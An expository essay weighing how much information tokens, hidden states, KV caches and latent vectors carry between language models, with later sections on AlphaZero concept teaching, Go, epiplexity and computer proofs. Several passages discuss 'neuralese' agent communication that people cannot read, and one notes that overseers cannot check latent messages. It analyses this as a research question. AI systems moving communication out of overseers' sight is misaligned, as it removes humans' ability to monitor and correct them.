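Ordinary language works between any two models that have learned it, but the sender has to write the message one token at a time. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, treats this as a severe limit. If a model chooses from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, about the size of one 16-bit number. The hidden state that the model uses to choose the token contains thousands of numbers. In the scenario, a fictional company overcomes the limit in March 2027 by feeding hidden states back into the model, "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information". The scenario calls these hidden states "neuralese" because, unlike English, they are hard for people to interpret.

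In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many as a token. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives a similar ratio and adds that a hidden state also reflects which other tokens the model considered and how likely each was, information that is lost when the model chooses one token. But Liu also points out that this limit on information applies to a single token, and a longer message can carry more. The 65,536 bits also measure only the size of the data sent.

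### The cache and the token behind it

When a model reads a token, it looks up a list of numbers for that token, called an embedding, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer also computes a key and a value for the token. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the earlier keys and averages the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The KV cache stores the keys and values so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

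Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each stores 2,048 numbers per token, half of them for keys and half for values:

36 × 2,048 × 16 = 1,179,648 bits per token

*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending one position of the cache takes 144 KiB. The token at that position, one of about 150,000 in the model's vocabulary, takes 17 bits. A receiver that has the same weights and the preceding text can compute the entire cache entry from the token. The conditional information (the number of bits the receiver still needs) is therefore at most 17, and the cache entry is about 70,000 times larger. For 120,000 tokens of text, the cache takes up 142 billion bits, more than the model's own weights, while the tokens take up about two million.

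The cache saves the receiver the work of processing the text. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point about a single model, which computes almost exactly the same things with or without a cache, but faster with one.

A similar objection applies to the loop in *AI 2027*. The last hidden state is fully determined by the text so far, which the next step already has, so feeding it back adds no new bits. But the computation it saves matters more here. In an ordinary model, layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed for earlier tokens, but the output of layer 36 can get back to layer 1 only as a token. A single pass has only 36 layers, so it can't recompute that output and then build on it. With the loop, each step starts from the previous step's last hidden state. *AI 2027* also makes this argument about successive operations, which is stronger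 than the comparison of bits.

The 17-bit bound fails when the sender continues in hidden states instead of words. In this procedure, called latent reasoning, the sender converts its final hidden state into the form of an embedding and reads it in place of the next token. The result doesn't correspond to any token, so the sender can't identify it with 17 bits. A receiver that hasn't seen the sender's text needs the vector itself, which takes 65,536 bits. The vector is still 18 times smaller than the cache entry, which the receiver can compute from it. A receiver that has the sender's text and instructions can repeat the latent steps instead, and needs almost no additional bits.

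### How much a single vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a vector a model can use. They put one vector in front of a text and adjusted only that vector, not the model's weights, until the model predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from published books. It worked equally well for fan fiction that appeared after the model's training, so the result was not just due to memorized books.

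Part of this achievement belongs to the model, which can predict much of an English passage without help. To separate the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues calculated

bits supplied = H(text) − H(text | vector)

where both terms are cross-entropies under the same model. The vector supplied about 4,866 bits for book passages. For random words, the longest text was only 792 tokens, but the vector supplied almost as many bits, about 4,541. The limit therefore depends on how many bits the model lacks and not on the length of the text.

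The vector has 65,536 bits, so the model could use only about 7% of them. That is enough for about 290 tokens at 17 bits each. The vector can replace 1,568 tokens of a book because the model needs only about three bits for each of those. So "over 1,000 times" is a fair estimate of the most that one vector can hold, measured in tokens of ordinary prose.

A vector produced in ordinary use probably holds far less text than those of Kuratov and colleagues, who ran a separate optimisation for each text. Methods that use a model to encode a text usually reach no more than ten tokens per vector without loss. Capacity also depends on the receiver. Pythia-1.4B and the newer Llama-3.2-1B use vectors of the same size, but Pythia could recover 160 tokens from one and Llama could recover 512.

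A model that can recover a text from a vector may still be unable to use it. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) added tokens one at a time to find the longest text that a model could reproduce perfectly from a vector. The resulting vectors reduced the model's performance on other tasks, and preventing the early layers from interacting with the vector restored it. The model can therefore reproduce every word from the vector but do less with it than with the same text written out.

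### Three readers and one question

Rossi and colleagues tested a case in which the receiver lacks most of the information its task requires. Three agents, each running Qwen3-8B, read different Wikipedia articles, at least 40,000 tokens each. A fourth agent had to use their messages to answer a question, such as what the highest elevation is in each of the five largest US states.

At Hinton's trillion bits per second, all three caches would reach the fourth agent in about a seventh of a second. But on every question, they filled its context window, the maximum length of text it can process at once, and left too little room for an answer. The obstacle is the receiver's capacity, which a faster channel doesn't increase.

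In their method, CacheBack, the receiver first sends its question to the senders. Each sender adds the question to the end of the articles it has already processed and measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to each earlier position. A simple average would favour a position that matches every word of the question slightly over one that matches a single important word closely. CacheBack corrects for this:

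score = Q × C²

Q is the average attention, and C is larger when the attention comes mainly from a few of the question's tokens. The sender then keeps the highest-scoring stretches of text, up to a limit, along with the first position and 40 latent steps computed after reading.

These are the results for 50 questions, with three answers to each. The last column shows how much of the evidence in the reference answers appeared in the messages.

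| Message to the receiver | Positions removed | Correct answers | Median time (seconds) | Evidence in messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | – | 19% | 19 | – |
| Written reports | – | 40.7% | 612 | 89.5% |
| CacheBack, 4-fold compression | 75% | 55.3% | 192 | 95.8% |
| CacheBack, 16-fold compression | 94% | 46% | 131 | 91.5% |
| CacheBack, 128-fold compression | 99% | 23% | 106 | 60.2% |

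The gain of 14.7 points at 4-fold compression is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 28 points. It is also the best result from seven compression settings, so it is probably somewhat inflated. At 16-fold compression, the advantage is only about five points. Tests with three other model families make it less likely that the gain is due to chance. The average gain across all four families, again at selected settings, was 13.5 points, with an interval from 6.5 to 20.3.

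Accuracy depends heavily on which positions the senders choose. When Rossi and colleagues replaced the receiver's question with an unrelated one about a small-business loan, accuracy at 16-fold compression fell from 46% to 23%. Sending fewer positions can also improve accuracy. The largest Ministral 3 model had room for every position, but it answered 44% of the questions correctly with all of them and 59% with one in 32.

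### Evidence, time and content

CacheBack could beat written reports by delivering evidence that the reports leave out, saving the time needed to write them, or conveying something that text can't express. The results support the first two.

The messages contained more of the evidence, 95.8% compared with 89.5%, but this evidence was ordinary text. For each position that came from an article, the sender transmitted the token's embedding, which the receiver could have looked up from the token's number in the vocabulary. Sending those numbers instead makes the payload 75 times smaller, and the receiver can still reconstruct the embeddings exactly. The reported experiments used the full vectors anyway, because sending the numbers would have saved negligible time on the fast links between their processors.

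On an ordinary wireless link at 300 million bits per second, the change would cut the transfer from 664 milliseconds to 9. Those times imply about 200 million bits per sender for the full vectors and 2.7 million for the shorter version. The 40 latent vectors take up 2.6 million bits of the shorter version, and the 3,000 or so tokens from the articles make up only a few per cent of it. Yet Rossi and colleagues counted evidence only in those tokens. Their text agents wrote reports instead of copying out passages, so we can't tell how much of the advantage would remain if they sent the same passages as plain text.

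Sending internal states saves time because a model can process a long text in parallel but has to write a report token by token. Writing the three reports took a median of 73 seconds even when Rossi and colleagues timed this step separately on one processor. In the main test, all 50 questions arrived at once, so slow writing also delayed other questions. The researchers expect a smaller advantage when an agent spends most of its time on other work, such as running software tests, and then writes a short message.

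Any information that text could not hold would have to be in the 40 latent vectors. Every CacheBack setting included all 40, so comparing the settings doesn't show what the vectors contributed.

### Agents that share their latent steps

The latent steps in CacheBack come from an earlier system, LatentMAS, which tests them more directly. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) gave the same question to four copies of a model, which acted as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each of the first three took up to 80 latent steps and passed its whole cache to the next agent, and only the solver wrote an answer. In a second arrangement, specialists in mathematics, science and programming worked separately, and another agent combined their results.

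A final hidden state doesn't have the same statistical pattern as an embedding, so LatentMAS converts it with a fixed matrix before reading it back in:

e = hWₐ, where Wₐ ≈ W⁺ₒᵤₜWᵢₙ

Here h is the hidden state and e is the new input. Wᵢₙ turns tokens into embeddings, Wₒᵤₜ turns hidden states into scores for each token, and the plus sign marks an approximate inverse. The matrix comes from the model's own weights, so it needs no training.

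Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS was about four times faster than the same agents communicating in text, and 2.8% and 4.6% more accurate on average in the two arrangements. Their headline figure of 14.6% is the first arrangement's average accuracy gain over a single model working alone. These percentages appear to be relative improvements. In the 24 comparisons the paper lists for Qwen3 models in the first arrangement, the average gain over text is only about 1.5 percentage points. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 5.1 points on one programming test, stayed the same on another, and fell slightly on two sets of science questions.

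Their theory suggests a much larger advantage. It states that a latent step in Qwen3-8B can be 377 times more efficient than text. That number fits a calculation in which each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state has one of three values:

4,096 × log₂ 3 / 17.2 ≈ 377

This count is more conservative than 16 bits per number, but it still measures a vector's capacity rather than the information a particular vector carries.

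On competition mathematics, fewer than 50 latent steps matched text agents that wrote over 20,000 tokens. This seems close to the theory, but the solver in LatentMAS still writes out its own reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B solved 17 with LatentMAS and wrote about 9,000 tokens. It solved 15 alone with 12,900 tokens, and 16 with text agents that wrote 38,600. Most of the text agents' writing was evidently unnecessary, and a system that skips it can be much faster even if its vectors contain nothing that words could not express.

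Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that passing on a cache has the same effect as giving the next agent the previous agent's outputs directly. This guarantees that the next agent receives all the information, but not that any of it is useful. All four agents had the question from the start, so in principle the solver could have computed every earlier latent step itself.

### Communication between different models

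Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, measured how the value of a cache depends on what the receiver already has. They used Qwen3-4B as both sender and receiver, divided the cache into 288 groups, and set some of them to zero. When the receiver could also read the problem, keeping ten groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. When the receiver had only the cache, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups and recovered only when they kept more. The payload was the same size in every test because the zeros took up as much space as the numbers they replaced.

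The sender's cache needs translation when the two models differ, because they may have different layer counts and use different numbers to represent the same thing. Chen and colleagues trained an adapter, a small additional network, to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have computed from the same text. They then trained it further to help the receiver answer correctly. They tested six pairings of different Qwen3 models on six benchmarks. When only the sender was given the problem, this method beat both text and an earlier cache-translation method in 33 of the 36 combinations. Transfer from a Mistral model to a Qwen model also beat text on the three benchmarks used to train the adapter.

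That training complicates the comparison, because an adapter can learn how to do a task as well as how to translate. In *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), for example, two copies of Qwen3-0.6B each received five paragraphs containing half of the evidence for an answer. An adapter condensed the sender's cache to the size of a single token's cache. The receiver then gave exactly the right answer to 25.3% of the questions, compared with 20.5% when the sender wrote up to 200 tokens. Using the condensed cache was also faster, at 94 milliseconds instead of 502.

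But a receiver that read all ten paragraphs itself got only 16.8% right. It already had all the evidence a message could contain, so the improvement must come from something other than extra evidence. The adapter was trained on the same kind of question, and may have helped the receiver pick out the relevant evidence or phrase its answers in the form the test required. The text message also raised the score above 16.8% without such training, so dividing the reading between two agents probably helped too.

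An adapter is part of the shared prior, and the receiver needs it before it can use the first message. The smallest adapter that *Latent Cache Flow* recommends for linking two different models is 13 megabytes, or about 100 million bits. Spread over thousands of messages, this adds a modest number of bits to each, but all the models can already communicate in English without an adapter.

### Does a wider channel improve reasoning?

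The dispute over bandwidth also concerns a single model's reasoning. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post that collects arguments on both sides, describes two losses of information each time a model writes a token. The model first reduces its hidden state to a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then keeps only the token it draws. If the discarded alternatives would have been useful later, the model has to work them out again or write more text to preserve them.

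This argument leaves out an advantage of text, which is that choosing a token rounds off small errors. The next step starts from that token's exact embedding, however noisy the hidden state was, so only errors large enough to change the choice survive. A hidden state passed on directly keeps its errors, and the next step can add more. Digital recordings survive repeated copying better than analog tape for the same reason. Rounding doesn't correct a wrong token, though, because the next step uses it in the same way as a right one.

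LatentMAS provides some evidence of this problem. Without the conversion matrix, the vectors drifted from the pattern of ordinary embeddings, and adding the matrix raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tasks. Even with the matrix, accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 latent steps and then levelled off or fell, whereas a reasoning model can often write thousands of tokens before its work stops improving. Zou and colleagues suggest that the extra steps may contain redundant or less useful information, but accumulated error would produce the same decline. Their models had not been trained to reason in vectors, and models with that training might remain stable for longer.

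The wider channel reduces efficiency most during training. When an ordinary model trains on the sentence "This is an example", it can predict all the words at once, because the correct input for each position is already in the text. With a loop of hidden states, the second position needs a vector that doesn't exist until the model has processed the first, so the model has to work through the sentence in order. In 2025, *AI 2027*'s best guess was that this inefficiency explained why leading companies had not, as far as its authors knew, adopted the idea in their best models. It predicted that better techniques would make the idea worthwhile by April 2027, but also considered it possible that the first AIs to automate AI research would still reason in mostly faithful English.

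A reply to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests that readable reasoning steps could help improve a model's abilities as well as monitor it, though the reply's author considers the specific proposal speculative. Text is also a format that tools, other models and users can all work with. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* proposes a compromise in which a model writes several English tokens at each step instead of one. Ten tokens would carry up to 170 bits and remain readable. The post's author, who reports having no formal education in computer science, doesn't explain how to make a model write ten good tokens at once.

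So far, the experiments give stronger evidence that wider channels save time than that they improve reasoning. LatentMAS is about four times faster than text agents but only slightly more accurate, and CacheBack's larger gain in accuracy came on tasks where the receiver was missing evidence.

People can't read latent vectors directly. In CacheBack's shorter format, a person could turn the token numbers back into passages from the articles, but the 40 latent vectors, which make up most of the message, would remain a list of numbers. LatentMAS has a debug mode that produces readable text alongside the latent steps, but someone checking the system would still have to confirm that the text matches what the vectors made the next agent do.

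## Teaching grandmasters chess ideas found inside AlphaZero

People can't read a hidden state, but they may be able to learn from examples chosen with its help. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. It plays better than any person. The researchers searched its hidden states for ideas that human games lack, then taught some of those ideas to four grandmasters.

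### From hidden states to a chess idea

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network reads a position and estimates which moves are good and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and it ends with one preferred line of play and many inferior ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of some idea, that idea should leave a trace in the hidden states for the positions along the line. Schut and colleagues represented the idea as a direction v, a list with one number for each number in the hidden state. They looked for the simplest v that satisfied

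v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the hidden state after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the hidden state after t moves of an inferior one. The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in v and a hidden state and adds the results, so it measures how strongly the hidden state points in the direction v. "Simplest" means that the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs, have the smallest possible sum, which makes most of them zero. A v consisting only of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the calculation needs some minimum difference between the two dot products. For a plan meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also included inferior lines that leave the preferred one a few moves later, which makes v less likely to mix several ideas.

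The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. In these positions, the stronger version had probably learned something late in training.

The researchers searched two late layers of the network, each with 16,384 numbers per position. To choose these layers, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in the hidden states. In one layer, they counted 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the other, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in the human games, so the extra directions must come from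 what the network computes about them.

Other work also suggests looking in late layers. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read from the network, although its training didn't encourage it to play like a person. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.

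### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most directions found this way are useless for teaching, because they represent something players already know or they apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each idea. They collected further positions in which the same v separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. For the student, they used a version of AlphaZero from partway through training that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They dropped any direction that had no such student, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

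The student then trained on some of the positions, adjusting its move probabilities to bring them closer to the final version's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers tested it on positions it had not seen. Because any lesson from a stronger player might help, they also trained a comparison student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student that saw examples of the idea improved much more. In one set of tests, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought it to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach.

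The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild v from the k most important directions in the human games, and again from the k most important directions in AlphaZero's:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

They kept an idea only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

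A positive score shows that v fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a grandmaster may already know the idea and rarely get to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas they found often combine familiar elements, and that the novelty is in where and how AlphaZero combines them.

In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move has weakened the cover around Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. With the pawn still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

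### The lesson and the test

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. In the first test, they tried to solve a set of puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations it had calculated. In the second test, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each player worked on three or four ideas, with four puzzles per idea in each test. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

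| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Most of the gain came from the first two players, while the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. After the lesson, scores were higher on eight of the 13 ideas, the same on three and lower on two. If the lesson had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to go either way, eight or more improvements would still occur about 5% of the time.

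Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. But 0.12 must be too low if they calculated it across the 13 ideas in the usual way. Eight gains and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3, however one distributes them, so the average gain is less than three times its standard error. This is still some evidence of improvement, but far weaker than the published figure suggests.

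The more serious problem is the lack of a human control group. The student network was compared with one that learned from random positions, but no grandmaster took both tests without the lesson or after a lesson on unrelated puzzles. In these puzzles, the natural move is often wrong. A player who has just seen a dozen such answers may start to distrust the first move that comes to mind, and so score better without having learned any particular idea. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that top players look for unobvious moves anyway. That may be so, but the same players missed three quarters of the answers in the first test.

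Each grandmaster also studied different ideas, so a larger improvement could reflect an easier idea or a quicker learner. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. The lesson probably helped, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the ideas found in the hidden states.

### How many bits the lesson took

A chess position takes fewer than 240 bits to record, because each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, and 64 × log₂ 13 is about 237. A player usually has about 32 legal moves, so each move takes about five bits. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, prints AlphaZero's lines for one puzzle, which contain 25 moves in all. That puzzle and its solution therefore take about 360 bits, and a lesson of 12 similar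 puzzles takes about 4,300.

The corresponding hidden states are far larger. Counting the starting position and the position after each of the 25 moves, one layer produces

26 × 16,384 × 16 = 6,815,744 bits

at 16 bits per number, or about 19,000 times as many as the puzzle. As with the hidden states that language models send each other, anyone who has the network can compute them from the positions. They would be no use to a grandmaster. Their role was to help the researchers decide which positions to show.

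At ten bits per second, a grandmaster could read the 4,300 bits in about seven minutes. The players needed much longer because they had to work out why each move was good, and the researchers suspect that more time would have produced deeper insights. The lesson also relies on the large amount of chess knowledge that grandmasters already share with AlphaZero. A beginner who had just learned the rules could copy out all 12 solutions correctly and would probably play no better afterwards. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected only players at that level to learn from examples alone.

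"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" proposes letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. This would add few bits to the exchange, but a player could find out why a tempting alternative fails. Matchers in the tangram experiments benefited similarly from being able to question the director.

### What Go players learned from machines

Go offers evidence from many more players. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the move the program would have chosen.

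The professionals' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and a larger share of those moves were good. This is consistent with players learning new ideas from machines, or at least becoming more willing to abandon old habits. However, a Go program judged the quality of the moves, so a player who had memorised a program's choices would score well without understanding them. The whole profession also gained access to the programs at around the same time, so the study has no comparable group of professionals who did not have access.

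People have learned chess ideas from AlphaZero by studying its games. Schut and colleagues mention one habit that human analysts noticed, its tendency to advance the pawns at the edges of the board. Such a habit is easy to describe and copy, but analysts who look for patterns they can name may miss the ones they have no words for, so the DeepMind team started from AlphaZero's hidden states.

### Structure for a receiver with limited computation

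The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training program both fit in a short file. Anyone with the random seed, enough computing power and a machine that reproduces every calculation exactly could run that file and obtain the trained network. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most about the length of the file. Shannon's theory also implies that the network contains almost no information beyond what was in the file, because a fixed calculation can't increase entropy.

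As with the 26-byte maths update, sending the network would save such a receiver only computation. But a grandmaster can't do thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips to discover that a bishop belongs on g5. The conditional information in classical theory therefore leaves out most of what AlphaZero could teach people.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use AlphaZero as one of their main examples of this problem. They propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Informally, it is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. To define it precisely, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

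P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

The vertical bars denote the program's length in bits, and E is an average over the possible data. The first term counts the bits needed to describe the regularities, and the second counts those needed for everything the program can't predict. Suppose three programs can describe the same data:

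| Program | Length (bits) | Unpredicted bits | Total (bits) | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as noise | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| Knows the recurring patterns | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1 million |
| Simulates the exact process | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 trillion |

An observer who can run only a thousand steps has to use the first program, so the epiplexity is 10 bits. With a million steps, the second program gives the shortest total, and the epiplexity rises to 300 bits. With a trillion steps, it falls to 50 bits, because the observer can run the process itself and no longer needs to know the patterns. AlphaZero's network is like the second program because it is long but fast enough to use during a game. An exhaustive search of every possible game would be like the third program.

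Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference between structure and noise with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off in steps, according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to do this, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, they made no progress, which means high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced a mixture of noise and moving patterns that the models kept getting better at predicting, and its epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short to write down, so Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes the processes.

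### Estimating epiplexity from a training curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues used neural networks and estimated how many bits each trained network had absorbed. Counting the weights would overstate this, as it did for whole-model copies. In their simpler method, sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each piece of training data using the current network's predictions, and both then train on it, so their networks stay identical. By the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the data would have taken with the trained network from the start leaves an estimate for the network itself:

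|P| ≈ Σᵢ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

Zᵢ is the i-th piece of data, Pᵢ is the network just before training on it, and P_M is the final network. The sum is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. The area is zero for random data because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data because the loss falls immediately.

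This estimate is convenient but not rigorous. Both quantities in the subtraction can be too high, so their difference can be too high or too low, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the time limit. A stricter method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher. The sender only needs to correct the student's predictions, which at each step takes a number of bits close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. This method gives an explicit code for the student but typically takes two to ten times as long to compute. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, although the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order.

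### More structure is not always more use

Finzi and colleagues also tested epiplexity on human chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then the final position. The other put the position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. In Shannon's theory, both versions contain the same total information. But working out a position from the moves only requires keeping track of the pieces, while inferring the moves from a position requires a better grasp of the board. With enough computation, the second version had higher entropy and epiplexity.

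The researchers then trained both models further on two new tasks. The model that had learned from the harder order was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, but the two models did about equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles. The epiplexity figure alone could not have predicted which task the extra structure would help with. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure is about, and doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

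Epiplexity can still correct a comparison based on raw bits. Of the text, chess and image data tested, the images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was unpredictable pixel detail. Such detail also inflated the bit count of the scanned recipe.

Applying epiplexity to a grandmaster would be harder. The time limit in these experiments is a number of arithmetic operations for training and running a neural network, and nobody knows the equivalent for a person studying 12 puzzles. A grandmaster also starts with decades of chess knowledge, whereas most of the networks started with no prior knowledge. The definition can account for prior knowledge if epiplexity is calculated conditional on a model the observer already has. Finzi and colleagues suggest using this version to find which additional data would teach a particular trained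 model the most, but they leave that for later work.

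## Mathematical proofs: what a reader gains from minutes of talk or terabytes of file

Readers of mathematics often have to work out the reasons for themselves, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did, even though giving reasons is the point of a proof. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote that when someone proves a significant theorem, one specialist can often explain the solution to another in minutes. An audience from the same subfield needs an hour's talk. The written version is a paper of 15 or 20 pages, which members of the subfield can read and understand in a few hours or perhaps days.

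At 160 words per minute and ten bits per word, a five-minute conversation carries about 8,000 bits and an hour's talk carries 96,000. A 20-page paper with 2,000 characters per page has about 8,000 words, or 80,000 bits. Ordinary prose of that length takes 34 minutes to read at 238 words per minute. A mathematician who spends three hours on the paper takes in about 7 bits per second, and one who spends two working days takes in 1.4, so both must spend most of their time thinking.

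Thurston explains that in conversation, people gesture, draw pictures and make sound effects, and the listener can interrupt, so both can concentrate on what is unclear. Speakers are more formal in front of an audience, and few listeners ask the questions on most people's minds. Writers translate their ideas into symbols and logic, and readers have to translate them back.

Pictures and gestures are extra bandwidth, so part of this explanation fits Hinton's view. But Thurston also recalls a case from a 1980 workshop in which only the audience changed. He could explain parts of a proof in two minutes to topologists, who study shapes without regard to exact distances. Analysts, who study functions and limits, would have needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand. For other parts, the reverse was true. The difference must come from what the listeners already knew, like the common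 ground between partners in the tangram game.

These are round numbers from memory, and Thurston doesn't report testing what anyone had understood. He was also defending himself, since he was replying to Jaffe and Quinn, who had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics (*Mathematical Illustration*, 2026). They objected in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published results and the importance of the written record. His testimony is good evidence that a listener's background matters a great deal, but weak evidence for a factor of 30.

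Thurston also distinguished between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. Appel and Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map relied on a massive computation and was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy arose because people still wanted to understand why the result was true, and had little to do with doubts about it.

### Two colours and 200 terabytes

A much larger computer proof concerns triples of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer to whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that you can do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

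It is easy to prove to someone that 7,824 is possible. A list with one colour per number takes 7,824 bits, and a computer can check it in a second. Proving that 7,825 is impossible means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings.

Heule and colleagues turned this into a problem in logic. Each number has a variable that is true for red and false for blue, and each triple gives two conditions:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)

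The left one rules out three blues and the right one rules out three reds. If a number appears in only one triple, you can colour it last to suit the other two, so you can ignore that triple. Repeating this step left 3,745 variables and 14,672 conditions. Since red and blue are interchangeable, the researchers also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that appears in the most triples.

One program then split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers, and split those into billions of smaller cases. Another program worked through every case until it reached a contradiction. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

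The complete proof, in a format that a separate program can check, fills almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. Heule and colleagues considered that too large to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte compressed list of the cases, from which anyone can rebuild the proof. The processor hours below are the sum of the times they give for solving, rebuilding and checking.

| What the reader receives | Payload (bits) | Processor hours to a checked proof |
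|---|---|---|
| The programs only | A few program files | About 51,000 |
| The list of cases | 544 billion | About 29,000 |
| The full proof | 1.6 quadrillion | About 16,000 |

More bits mean less work for the reader's computer, but all three readers end up knowing the same thing. At Hinton's trillion bits per second, the full proof would arrive in 27 minutes, but checking it on 800 cores would then take 20 hours.

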